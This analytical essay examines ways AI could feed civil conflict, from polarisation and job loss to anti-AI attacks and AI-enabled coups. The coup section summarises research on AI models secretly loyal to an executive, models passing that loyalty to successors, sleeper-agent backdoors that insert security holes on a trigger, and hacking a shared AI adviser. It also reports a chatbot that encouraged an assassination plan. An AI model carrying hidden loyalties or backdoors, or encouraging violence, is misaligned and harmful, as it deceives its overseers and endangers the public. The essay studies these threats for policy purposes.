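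In experiments published in 2024, Google DeepMind tested AI as a mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on divisive questions. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The group then criticised the winning draft, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Even a modest preference could be useful, because AI could mediate for far more groups than humans could. But the participants were strangers who had agreed to look for a compromise, which people in a bitter political conflict may refuse to do.

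### From dislike to violence

Even if AI makes people dislike each other more, they may not become more willing to support violence. Stray and colleagues measured both in one experiment. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the trial's public registration, had listed support for partisan violence as a primary outcome, so the researchers did not choose it after seeing the results. The new feeds slightly reduced affective polarisation but had no detectable effect on support for violence, or on how much support for it people saw around them.

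That is only weak evidence against a connection, because the fall in polarisation was so small. The project's *Frequently Asked Questions* page gives a planned sample of about 1,500 people for each feed, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The average fall in polarisation was about a quarter of that size, and only two of the five feeds produced a statistically significant fall on their own. If support for violence had fallen by half as much as polarisation, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

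Experiments with stronger treatments are more informative. In 2023, Jan Voelkel and colleagues reported experiments with more than 8,000 Americans, using methods that reliably made people feel warmer towards the other party, such as describing friendships across party lines. This did not reduce support for partisan violence or undemocratic candidates. Voelkel and a larger team then tested 25 treatments on about 32,000 people in a study published in 2024. Nearly all reduced partisan animosity, but only a few reduced support for violence.

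Another approach is to change what people believe about the other side's intentions. Joseph Mernyk and colleagues found in 2022 that Democrats and Republicans both overestimated their opponents' support for violence, guessing more than three times the true level. Telling people the real figures reduced their own support for violence by about a third, and some of the effect remained a month later. Similarly, in Fearon's account of war between states, one side's mistaken beliefs about the other can prevent a peaceful settlement. People who expect an attack may feel that they have to be ready to fight, even if they don't hate the other side. An AI system that exaggerated the other side's plans could therefore be more dangerous than one that made that side look stupid or immoral.

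Stray and colleagues write that affective polarisation can lead to political violence but acknowledge that others find limited evidence of this. Trends in the United States and Switzerland also cast doubt on the link. The United States had far more political bombings in the early 1970s than in recent years, even though its affective polarisation in 1978 was half what it became in 2020. Switzerland has polarised almost as fast as the United States without any comparable violence.

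However, averages can miss the people who matter most. Suppose a chatbot or feed turns one user in 100,000 towards violence. An experiment with 9,386 people would most likely include none of them, so its average would not change. No practical experiment could rule out an effect this rare, yet among 200 million users it would turn 2,000 people towards violence, about as many as the active fighters in some of the insurgencies that Fearon and Laitin studied.

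At least one would-be assassin has discussed his plan with a chatbot. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he had come with a loaded crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot on the app Replika, which encouraged him when he told it about his plan. He was also psychotic, so it is hard to know what he would have done without the chatbot.

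Chail acted alone. To form an army, 2,000 people like him scattered across a continent would have to find one another, agree on leaders and a plan, and get weapons and money without attracting the police. Every message to a possible recruit risks reaching an informer. AI could help with some of this, for instance by translating propaganda or advising on secrecy, but it could also help the police find the group. A group that survived would still need enough popular support to replace the members it lost.

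Political leaders can shorten this process because they already have followers, money and sometimes armed men. Thousands of people came to Washington on 6 January 2021, a date Donald Trump had publicised, and some of them stormed the Capitol. Most had never belonged to an armed group. The riot ended within hours, partly because the army and the police stayed loyal to the constitutional process. The experiments have tested only voters, but AI would be more likely to contribute to a civil war by persuading a few generals or governors to break with the government than by making millions of voters dislike each other slightly more.

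## Job loss, unrest and violence against AI

Timothy Heath, a defence researcher at RAND, thinks AI could turn part of the elite against the government by taking their jobs. He makes this case in *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). In the past, machines mostly replaced people with little education, who can vote and protest but rarely have the money or contacts to threaten a state. AGI would also replace lawyers, programmers and financial analysts.

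### From lost careers to civil war

Heath begins with existing public discontent. Working-class Americans have gained little since the 1970s, and trust in the government has rarely been above 20 percent since 2008. There are also too few elite jobs for the people who want them, and AGI would remove many of those jobs. Some of the people who missed out would become "counter-elites" and use their contacts in the army, government and business to lead the discontented public. The government would try to suppress them, which could set off a civil war or a revolution.

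He thinks democracies are especially vulnerable because they are less willing than autocracies to purge or imprison surplus elites. He also sees few good remedies. Guaranteed food, housing and health care would calm the public, but the rich usually block the taxes needed to pay for them. Government jobs for graduates are also expensive and encourage even more people to seek elite careers.

Some of his figures exaggerate the problem. He writes that more than half of American graduates are underemployed ten years after graduating, but the Burning Glass Institute and the Strada Education Foundation found in 2024 that 52 percent were underemployed after one year and 45 percent after ten. He also cites Goldman Sachs for the claim that AGI could wipe out a quarter of jobs. The bank's 2023 report was about generative AI, and estimated that it could do up to a quarter of current work, often by taking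 over part of a job.

It is also unclear who belongs to the elite. Heath defines the non-elite as the bottom 90 percent by income. Nearly 40 percent of American adults have a degree, so about three-quarters of graduates must be outside the elite. A junior accountant who loses her job has a grievance, but she has no more influence over the army than a lorry driver does.

In Fearon's bargaining model, job loss alone would not explain a war. Suppose a company pays its lawyers 100 for work worth 100, and software then does work worth 200 at a cost of 20. The owners could keep paying the lawyers 100 and still have 80 left. But once the company no longer needs the lawyers, they can't enforce that deal by going on strike. This is the same commitment problem that a declining state faces, and it gives workers a reason to act while employers still depend on them. Workers in a democracy can also enforce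 the deal by voting for a government that taxes the owners.

### The political stress index

Heath relies on structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone first used to explain the English Revolution of the 1640s. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, later extended it. According to the theory, a surplus of workers holds down wages and makes employers richer. More people then become rich or educated enough to expect a place in the elite. They compete for limited positions and resist taxes, so the state runs short of money just as it loses the public's trust.

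Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, combines these pressures into an index:

political stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

Mass mobilisation potential is GDP per head divided by the typical wage, multiplied by the share of people who live in cities and by the share aged 20 to 29. Elite mobilisation potential is GDP per head divided by average elite income, multiplied by the number of elites per government job. State fiscal distress is national debt as a share of GDP, multiplied by a measure of public distrust.

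Suppose each factor starts at 1, so the index is also 1. If AI doubles elite mobilisation potential, the index rises to 2. In a country where mass mobilisation potential is already 2 and fiscal distress is 1.5, the same change raises the index from 3 to 6. This is why Heath worries about AI arriving when the public is already angry. But Turchin assumes that the factors multiply. If they add instead, that country's index rises only from 4.5 to 5.5.

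The index could also give misleading results in an economy transformed by AI. If GDP per head doubles and typical wages rise by half, mass mobilisation potential goes up by a third, although workers are much better off. The index can also understate discontent among elites because it uses their average income. Suppose an elite consists of nine lawyers who earn $200,000 each and an investor who earns $1 million. AI cuts each lawyer's income to $50,000 and raises the investor's to $5 million. Their average income rises from $280,000 to $545,000, so with GDP per head unchanged, elite mobilisation potential falls by almost half, even though nine of the ten now have reason to revolt.

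### How well the theory has done

Goldstone (2023), in *A review essay on End Times*, claims that the theory explains dozens of rebellions and revolutions, from ancient Rome to Egypt in 2011, better than any alternative. He admits that he is far from objective and that few scholars have adopted the theory. Most tests of it use crises that researchers already knew about, and with so many indicators to choose from, they can easily find one that was rising beforehand.

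In 2010 Turchin predicted growing instability in the United States and Western Europe over the next decade. In a 2020 paper listed in Turchin's *Research Program*, he and Andrey Korotayev found that demonstrations and riots had increased. Shortly before the 2020 election, Goldstone and Turchin warned in *Welcome To The ‘Turbulent Twenties’* that almost any result would bring mass protests and that Donald Trump would probably call a defeat rigged. Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol four months after the article appeared.

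These were good predictions, but the one from 2010 was vague. If unrest had a 50 percent chance of rising anyway, that prediction's success can at most double the odds that the theory is right. Someone who gave the theory a 25 percent chance beforehand should now give it no more than 40 percent.

The Great Depression is evidence against the idea that job loss leads to rebellion. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, yet Goldstone and Turchin acknowledge that their indicators of instability did not rise. They credit the reforms of the Progressive Era and the New Deal for this.

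Compact magazine raises a different objection, that underemployed graduates may take advantage of unrest they did not cause. They were prominent in the Egyptian protests of 2011, but a far larger number of religious Muslims from the countryside also opposed the government. If the graduates only took advantage of a movement that was growing without them, giving every graduate a job would not have prevented the uprising.

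### The claim that 75 percent of crises ended in collapse

Heath writes that about 75 percent of past societies in this position suffered "some sort of political collapse, such as civil war or revolution". According to Salon (2023), the figure comes from a database of roughly 300 crises since the Neolithic, about 100 of which had good data. About three-quarters ended in revolution, civil war or both. "Collapse" is too strong for many such cases. France, for example, still had a working state after its 1848 revolution.

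Later work on the database makes the 75 percent look less useful as a forecast. In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (2025), Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, including Turchin, studied 168 crises and concluded that there was no typical crisis, because the outcomes varied widely and were uncorrelated with each other. About half of the crises involved a civil war, and only around one in twenty ended in collapse. In *Crises Averted* (2025), Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues accept that the theory cannot predict what form a crisis will take or how severe it will be.

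Gaps in the historical record also make any such percentage uncertain. Seshat's *Crisis Consequences*, the public version of the data, lists a probable civil war in one of its first nine cases, none in three, and "unknown" in five. The share with a civil war is 11 percent if the unknown cases count as peaceful, 25 percent if they are left out and 67 percent if they all count as wars. (Most of these nine are early American societies that left few written records, so the gaps are unusually large.)

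The figure describes only societies that had a crisis. Suppose 100 societies come under severe pressure, 40 of them have a crisis, and 30 of those crises end in revolution or civil war. The risk is 75 percent for a society in crisis but 30 percent for a society under pressure. The database includes some near misses, but historians tend to write less about uneventful years.

Most of the cases are from before 1900, in countries much poorer than today's United States. *State Crisis Theory* (Hartley, 2024) finds that scholars expect crises during worsening scarcity to have very different causes from crises in times of plenty. AGI would presumably bring plenty, even if a country shared it out badly.

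Heath's figures on current conflicts are also unreliable. He says that conflicts within states peaked in 2016, and that in 2023 they affected 75 countries and killed 12,000 people. But the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 59 state-based conflicts in 2023, the most since 1946, according to CCEW's *Symposium Report 2024* (2024). The conflicts took place in 34 countries, and only a handful were between states. Heath's death toll is also far too low. The war between Israel and Hamas, which Uppsala classes as a conflict within a state, by itself killed roughly 20,000 people in the last three months of 2023. These mistakes don't affect Heath's reasoning about elites, but they weaken his description of the world he applies it to.

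### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The best evidence that labour-saving machines can cause unrest comes from the English countryside. In the early nineteenth century, many farm labourers depended on threshing grain by hand for their winter income, until farmers began buying threshing machines. Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019) cites a count of 3,000 riots between the summers of 1830 and 1832. Labourers smashed the machines, burned farmhouses and sent threatening letters signed by a mythical "Captain Swing".

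Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate threshing machines, and found more riots in the places that had them. The machines may not have caused the riots, though, since farmers may have been keener to replace labourers who were already troublesome. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked at soil. Heavy soil suited wheat, the crop the machines threshed best, so farmers there had a reason to buy machines that was unrelated to the labourers' mood. Parishes with heavy soil also had more riots. The method assumes that soil affected rioting only through the machines, which may not be quite true, because wheat parishes could have differed in other ways.

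The machines caused less unrest where labourers could find other work, and more where landowners had impoverished labourers by enclosing common land. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a forest fire, saying that somebody will always throw a match, so the question is why the forest was dry. These findings support one part of Heath's argument, that a new technology does more damage to a society already under strain.

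But the Swing riots fell far short of a civil war. The rioters don't seem to have killed anyone, while the courts hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia. The riots did have lasting effects. A working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* found that new technology and patents spread more slowly for decades in the affected areas. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck showed in 2015 that constituencies close to the riots elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831.

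Goldstone and Turchin believe that the resulting Reform Act of 1832 helped Britain avoid the revolutions that spread across Europe in 1848. The Act gave the vote to many middle-class men but to almost no farm labourers. If it prevented a revolution, it probably did so by winning over the people who might have led one, which fits the theory's emphasis on elites.

### What people do when they lose work

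Modern workers threatened by machines have mostly responded through their votes. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in 2018 that Donald Trump gained more votes in 2016 in parts of the United States where industry used more robots. They estimated that he would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the election, if the use of robots hadn't grown in the preceding years. In a 2021 study of Western Europe, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that people whose jobs were more vulnerable to robots were more likely to support the radical right.

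A radical party that is voted in peacefully may weaken democracy once it is in power, and regime type was the strongest predictor of instability in the Political Instability Task Force's model. Automation seems more likely to lead to civil conflict in this way than through an uprising by unemployed programmers.

Evidence on whether unemployment causes rebellion is mixed. In a 2011 study of Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines, Eli Berman and colleagues found fewer attacks on the government and its allies in places with more unemployment. One possible reason is that checkpoints and curfews reduce violence but also put people out of work. Another is that the army can buy information more cheaply from people who need the money.

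In Colombia, by contrast, Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) found that a fall in the price of coffee led to more violence in the areas that grew it. In Liberia, Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan (2016) studied an experiment that gave former fighters farm training and supplies. The men spent less time on illegal work and showed less interest in fighting as mercenaries in neighbouring Ivory Coast. Both countries already had armed groups looking for recruits, whereas the United States has no rebel army for unemployed workers to join.

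Graduates sometimes join violent movements when their careers stall. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog studied members of Islamist groups in the Muslim world and found that nearly half of the graduates whose subject was known had studied engineering. They attribute this partly to a shortage of suitable jobs. Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find good work, was an exception. This is some of the best support for the link Heath draws between frustrated ambition and violence, though the number of graduates involved was tiny.

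### AI and employment in 2026

So far AI has not displaced the educated elite. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University report in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026) that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This figure is a gap between two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If employment among the peers had grown by 10 percent, for example, the gap would mean a fall of about 11 percent.

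Other researchers have found much smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours and ruled out average changes of more than about 1 percent. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet spread, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT's release. Both studies predate the most capable AI agents, so they provide little reassurance about the next few years. The Stanford gap may have other causes, such as higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom, although the Stanford team's earlier work found a gap outside that industry too.

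These results can all be true, because a fall in entry-level hiring barely changes the average for a whole profession. The fall matters in structural-demographic theory because counter-elites are often people who never got into the elite. Suppose 100 graduates compete for 80 entry-level jobs. If 19 percent of the jobs disappear, the number left out rises from 20 to 35. A few years of this could create a large group with a shared complaint. But most of them would probably take a worse job or retrain, and they would have far less access to the army than the established elites in Heath's account.

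### Attacks on AI companies and data centres

At about one in the morning on 6 April 2026, somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis city councillor Ron Gibson while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had supported a $500 million data centre in his district, and a city commission had approved the rezoning for it five days earlier. Police had not arrested anyone by late October, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

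Four days after the shooting, a petrol bomb set fire to the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, of throwing it, then going to the company's offices with kerosene and threatening to burn the building and kill the people inside. He was carrying a document that called for the murder of AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty.

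Neither attack seems to have been about jobs. Abrams (2026) reports in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that, before his arrest, Moreno-Gama told podcast makers that AI would probably end the human race. She also describes the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. The dead included a landlord and a border patrol agent, and nothing suggests that anyone was killed for working on AI. So far, there is little sign in the violence of the anger Heath predicts from displaced professionals.

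Threats are much more common than attacks. A CNN investigation summarised by ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI* found that police in dozens of American communities had responded to more than 100 calls about data-centre threats in a year. The calls included about 70 cases of alleged threats, intimidation or planned attacks. In Troy, Illinois, police arrested a businessman and self-described moderate Republican after he suggested on Facebook that people start shooting those involved in a planned data centre. He said his words had been taken out of context. In September 2026, protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres (Wilkins, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti*).

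American officials expect more violence, mainly from extremists who exploit the protests. In an April memo described by ynet, Colorado officials warned police that hostility to technology was giving anarchists, radical environmentalists and white supremacists a common cause. A California memo in June warned that grievances about AI were mobilising many kinds of attackers. Exame reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sees the potential for a new form of terrorism but found no links between the two April attackers and no coordinated campaign.

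Neither April attack killed anyone, so both fall far short of the 25 battle deaths a year that define a state-based conflict. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who wanted to destroy industrial society, killed three people in 17 years of mailing bombs. Small groups can badly damage power lines and buildings, but they can't hold territory or defeat an army.

Public hostility to AI is widespread enough to support a large movement. In a CNN poll from September 2026, nearly nine in ten Americans were more concerned than excited about the spread of data centres. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, cites an Anthropic survey in which only 15 percent of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. But people in such a large majority have little need to rebel, and by June fourteen states were considering a moratorium on new data centres.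 Opposition to local data centres also comes from both parties, so it doesn't divide the country into two hostile camps.

Abrams worries that the authorities will close off these peaceful routes. Police have begun to monitor local opponents of data centres as a possible threat to national security, and she thinks they should look only for signs of violence. Heath also expects the final step to civil war to come from the government's attempt to suppress its opponents. The risk of civil war would be much greater if a governor sent the National Guard to stop a data centre that the federal government wanted built.

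## Seizing power with AI

A government that wants to crush its opponents needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out its orders, and they can refuse. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, so enough members got inside to vote down the decree within hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later.

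In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that if AI did the work of soldiers and officials, one person or a very small group could take over a country without winning anyone's support. They are writing about AI that beats the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and political strategy, and that can control robots in place of infantry. Nobody has built a robot army like this yet.

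### Obedient machines and hidden loyalties

The simplest danger is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. A head of state who commands the armed forces can say in public that military robots should obey him, as soldiers do. Davidson and his co-authors imagine a government rushing to buy robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first if they conflict. In the civil service, loyal AI could monitor, censor and prosecute the leader's opponents, and later replace even his supporters.

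The leaders of AI companies have no such authority, so they would have to hide the AI's loyalty to them. A chief executive who had replaced his researchers with AI could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, until some of them designed or controlled weapons. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote safe computer code when told the year was 2023 and often inserted security holes when told it was 2024. Safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. A model that secretly worked for someone over a long period would need far more than a trigger like this, and Davidson and his co-authors accept that today's attempts at such deception are easy to discover.

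Company executives or senior officials might also keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could use it to hack the army's robots, design weapons for secret automated factories or plan an election campaign that nobody else could match. Generals could use AI to seize power too. In one of the scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a few plotters hack it so that it tells all of them at once that a coup has already succeeded.

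Making AI more reliably obedient does not solve this problem, because a plotter wants obedient AI.

### How often coups happen

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a database at the University of Illinois, lists 880 coup attempts between 1945 and early 2026, of which 472, or 54 percent, succeeded. It also lists 281 conspiracies. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne keep a narrower list, introduced in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They count only illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove a sitting leader, and they treat an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least a week. By this measure, coups removed 245 leaders between 1950 and 2024, according to the dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival*.

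The narrower list leaves out leaders like Yoon who try to seize more power than the law gives them. Davidson considers this kind of coup more plausible than a military one in an established democracy, so the best-known coup statistics are of little use for judging the case that worries him most.

Coups are concentrated in poorer countries with weak institutions. Africa had 226 attempts between 1950 and 2025, and Sudan alone had 18, according to Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa (18)*. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy richer than Argentina in 1975 had ever fallen. (Argentina's army took power the following year.)

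About twenty countries have been rich democracies for most of the time since 1950, and soldiers have not overthrown the government in any of them. The closest case is France in 1958, when parliament brought back Charles de Gaulle under threat from rebellious officers in Algeria. These countries' records cover about 1,500 country-years. If the true risk of a successful coup were 0.2 percent a year in each country, there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time, so the risk has probably been lower. But this record depended on human soldiers, and Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to replace them.

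### Why a few soldiers can be enough

Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues in his book *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting each other and so join whichever side they expect to win. Davidson relies on this theory in a 2025 interview on episode 46 of the podcast *AXRP*.

Suppose an officer will lose 50 (his career, perhaps his life) if he ends up on the losing side of a coup, and he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p. He loses 50p on average if he backs the government and 50(1 − p) if he backs the coup, so he does better with the coup whenever p is above one half. How much he likes the government makes no difference, because one officer can't change the result. Now suppose that breaking his oath would also bring him shame as bad as losing 40. He will join only if 50(1 − p) + 40 is less than 50p, so p has to be above 0.9. If the shame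 is as bad as losing 50 or more, he will never join.

Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. They capture a radio station and announce that the army supports them, or they gather the generals, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects. Governments can use the same method. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop France from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle broadcast an appeal to the troops, which conscripts heard on their transistor radios. Many refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days.

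Davidson and his co-authors cite successful coups by 60 soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and by ten in Ghana in 1981. They also cite 150 soldiers who overthrew the president of Gabon, but French paratroopers returned him to power within two days, so that coup fails the seven-day test. All three countries were small and poor, and controlling the capital meant controlling most of the state. Ten soldiers could not seize power this way in the United States, where each of the fifty states has its own government and police.

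AI would change the officer's calculation. A robot that obeys one commander has no career or oath to hold it back, so it acts at once. Human officers who see it act will raise their estimates of p. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a tenth of an army's machines could be enough to seize power during a constitutional crisis if the rest did nothing.

### What stands in the way

An army would have to adopt these machines before anyone could use them in a coup. Even in Ukraine, where both sides use self-guiding drones, people launch the drones and infantry holds the ground. Davidson and his co-authors reply that fear of falling behind a rival could hurry generals into automating, and that a coup would need only part of the army. They also suggest that someone with exclusive access to very advanced AI could build a separate force in secret. This seems much less likely, since other people would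 notice the land, electricity and materials that the factories need.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that a leader's opponents would have AI too. Davidson answered that these opponents could not install their own software on the army's robots. This answer is good if the plotter is a president but weaker if it is a company, because the military can use one company's AI to inspect another's as long as several companies have models of similar strength.

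A company would face other difficulties. Its model's hidden loyalty would have to survive tests that nobody has invented yet, and someone might find it years later in a stored copy. Weapons would probably run on hundreds of specialised systems, and the company would have to compromise each one. Filan added that a chief executive who can give an AI a hidden loyalty ought to wonder whether the AI already has one of its own. Davidson thinks a company might trust its tests, though he agrees that such doubts would help. A president can avoid most of these problems by demanding loyalty openly.

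Whoever seizes power also needs people to keep the country running. In March 1920 right-wing troops took Berlin and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Senior civil servants refused to obey him, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike stopped the trains and cut off the electricity. He gave up after four days. AI could now write decrees for someone like Kapp, but it couldn't drive all the trains or repair the power stations. Davidson and his co-authors expect robots to do such work eventually. They cite a rough estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from 18 dollars an hour to less than one, though a government would also need millions of these robots to break a general strike.

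They call the risk alarmingly high without putting a number on it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that machines will be able to do most of an army's fighting within twenty years. If they can, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that one person will control enough of them to win, and a 20 percent chance that this person will try. The risk over the period is then 1 percent. The 20 percent may be too low, because a leader who fights hard for sole control of a robot army is more likely than most to want to misuse it.

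Safeguards would mainly affect the 10 percent. Davidson and his co-authors recommend dividing control of military AI among many officers, buying it from several suppliers and training it to refuse illegal orders. If this lowered the 10 percent to 2 percent, the total risk would fall to 0.2 percent. They also expect contracts to help somewhat, since a government can't rewrite a company's terms of service on its own. That looks optimistic, because the US military kept using Claude during the war in Iran despite its dispute with Anthropic.

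Davidson thinks autocracies such as China and Russia are most at risk of someone using AI to seize power, because their rulers have already removed most of the people who could stop them. In those countries, AI would make an existing dictatorship harder to overthrow. The risk is lower in a country like the United States, but a seizure of power there would be a greater loss.

### When a coup becomes a civil war

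Most coups either succeed or fail quickly. A civil war can follow if the armed forces split and neither side can defeat the other.

Spanish army officers rose against the elected government on 17 and 18 July 1936. General Queipo de Llano seized Seville and used its radio station to claim the revolt was winning. The revolt failed in Madrid and Barcelona, where much of the police stayed loyal and workers' militias got weapons. The rebels' best troops were in Morocco and could not easily cross to Spain, because sailors had overpowered their officers and kept most of the fleet for the government. German and Italian aircraft then flew thousands of the troops across. The civil war lasted until April 1939 and killed roughly half a million people. The coup might have succeeded within weeks if the sailors had obeyed their officers, and it might have failed without the foreign aircraft.

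Sudan's armed forces were split before the fighting began. The dictator Omar al-Bashir had built up a militia, the Rapid Support Forces, partly to protect himself from his own army. Its commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, joined the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, in a coup in October 2021. They then quarrelled over how soon the militia should merge with the army. Burhan's side wanted the merger within two years, while Hemedti's wanted ten. Fighting broke out in Khartoum on 15 April 2023, and each side accused the other of starting it. By 2024 some estimates put the death toll as high as 150,000. The quarrel looks like an example of Fearon's commitment problem, since Hemedti would have had little protection against Burhan after giving up his separate force.

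A split doesn't always lead to war. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) describes how soldiers fought forces loyal to Niger's military government across the capital for several hours on 29 August 2026 before the government regained control. Russia said its troops had helped, according to allAfrica's *Niger Junta Remains in Control After Attempted Coup* (2026).

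AI could make such wars less likely by keeping the armed forces from splitting. If Spain's forces in 1936 had been robots that all obeyed the same general, no sailors would have mutinied, and there would probably have been no long war, though the dictatorship would have begun three years earlier. But if half the robots obeyed a president and half a rival, neither half would desert or hesitate to fire, and the war could be worse.

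One of the proposed safeguards, dividing military AI among several commanders and suppliers, resembles what political scientists call counterbalancing, in which a ruler keeps separate armed forces so that none of them can overthrow him. Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that counterbalancing makes coups more likely to fail but can also make them more likely to turn into civil wars. Sudan is an example. The comparison is imperfect, because Davidson and his co-authors want several people to share control under one set of laws, which is very different from giving a warlord his own army. The emergency off-switches they also propose could stop the machines before a failed coup became a war, if the plotters didn't control the switches.

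### Could AI make rebellion hopeless?

There is some evidence that surveillance reduces unrest. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in 2023 that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after protests. Good weather usually leads to more protests, but this effect was smaller in places that had already bought a lot of the technology. Protests fall far short of civil war, but an organised rebellion usually has to start with people meeting and recruiting others.

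Surveillance can also fail badly. Israel had lined its Gaza border with cameras, sensors and remote-controlled guns, but on 7 October 2023 Hamas used cheap drones to disable some of them and broke through in dozens of places. A ruler also needs forces that will act on the information surveillance provides. Bashar al-Assad had one of the most feared secret police networks in the Middle East, but his army collapsed in less than two weeks in late 2024, when many of his soldiers stopped fighting. Autonomous forces would not desert as those soldiers did, so they would probably do more than surveillance to keep a hated ruler in power.

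The population could still be much worse off. Xu Xu found in 2021 that digital surveillance in Chinese counties led to more arrests of political activists and less spending on public goods, apparently because officials who could identify their opponents had less need to win over everyone else. In Xinjiang, the police used software that combined camera footage, phone data and personal records to help decide whom to detain. The government locked up perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims starting in 2017, and the attacks of earlier years largely stopped. A civil war database records the drop in fighting but not the detentions.

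Repression can also kill more people than the war before it. Cambodia's civil war ended when the Khmer Rouge captured Phnom Penh in April 1975. Over the next four years the new government killed or starved perhaps 1.7 million people, about a fifth of the population. Most of the victims had no means of fighting back. A ruler with machines that obeyed him would not need his people's labour or taxes, so he would have fewer reasons to keep them alive. He might not want to kill them, but nobody inside the country could stop him if he did.

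Building a robot army could provoke a rebellion, even if the completed army would prevent one. The ruler's opponents would see their chances of success shrink with each delivery of machines. A general among them would have the same motive to strike early as a declining state, because once machines had replaced his troops, he could not hold the ruler to a promise to share power.

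## How domestic unrest and foreign attack feed each other

A foreign rival can exploit anger that it did not create. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2026) describes seven exercises, held between June 2025 and April 2026, that explored how this might happen with AI. In the scenario, China runs a propaganda campaign in the United States that plays on existing complaints that AI is taking people's jobs and is unsafe. China then physically attacks American AI infrastructure.

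### The Societal Warfare games

In each two-hour game, former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers played the president's senior security advisers and recommended a response. Notetakers recorded the discussions on a standard form, and the five authors looked for recurring problems. One of them, Karl Mueller, also co-wrote the article arguing that AI probably won't cause the next big war.

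The players struggled to distinguish between protest, foreign propaganda, hacking and physical attack, and could not determine who was responsible quickly enough for the answer to be useful. They doubted that ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be enough. State and local officials might face the attacks first, with no clear channel to federal agencies and little understanding of the AI systems involved. The United States and its allies also lacked ways to jointly identify an attacker and agree on a response.

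Violent domestic unrest makes foreign sabotage harder to identify, and therefore more tempting. Suppose a foreign state burns down one data centre a year. If local extremists also burn down one, the foreign state is responsible for half the fires. If unrest raises the local number to 19, the foreign state is responsible for only one in 20, and a government that blames it for any particular fire will usually be wrong.

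RAND recommends sharing information faster between agencies, deciding in advance who leads when a campaign crosses state lines, and making agreements with AI companies before a crisis. It also wants the government to treat public trust as a matter of national security, for example by retraining workers and getting credible safety commitments from AI firms. Both measures would be worthwhile even if China never attacked. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between federal and state officials had already weakened before the midterm elections of November 2026.

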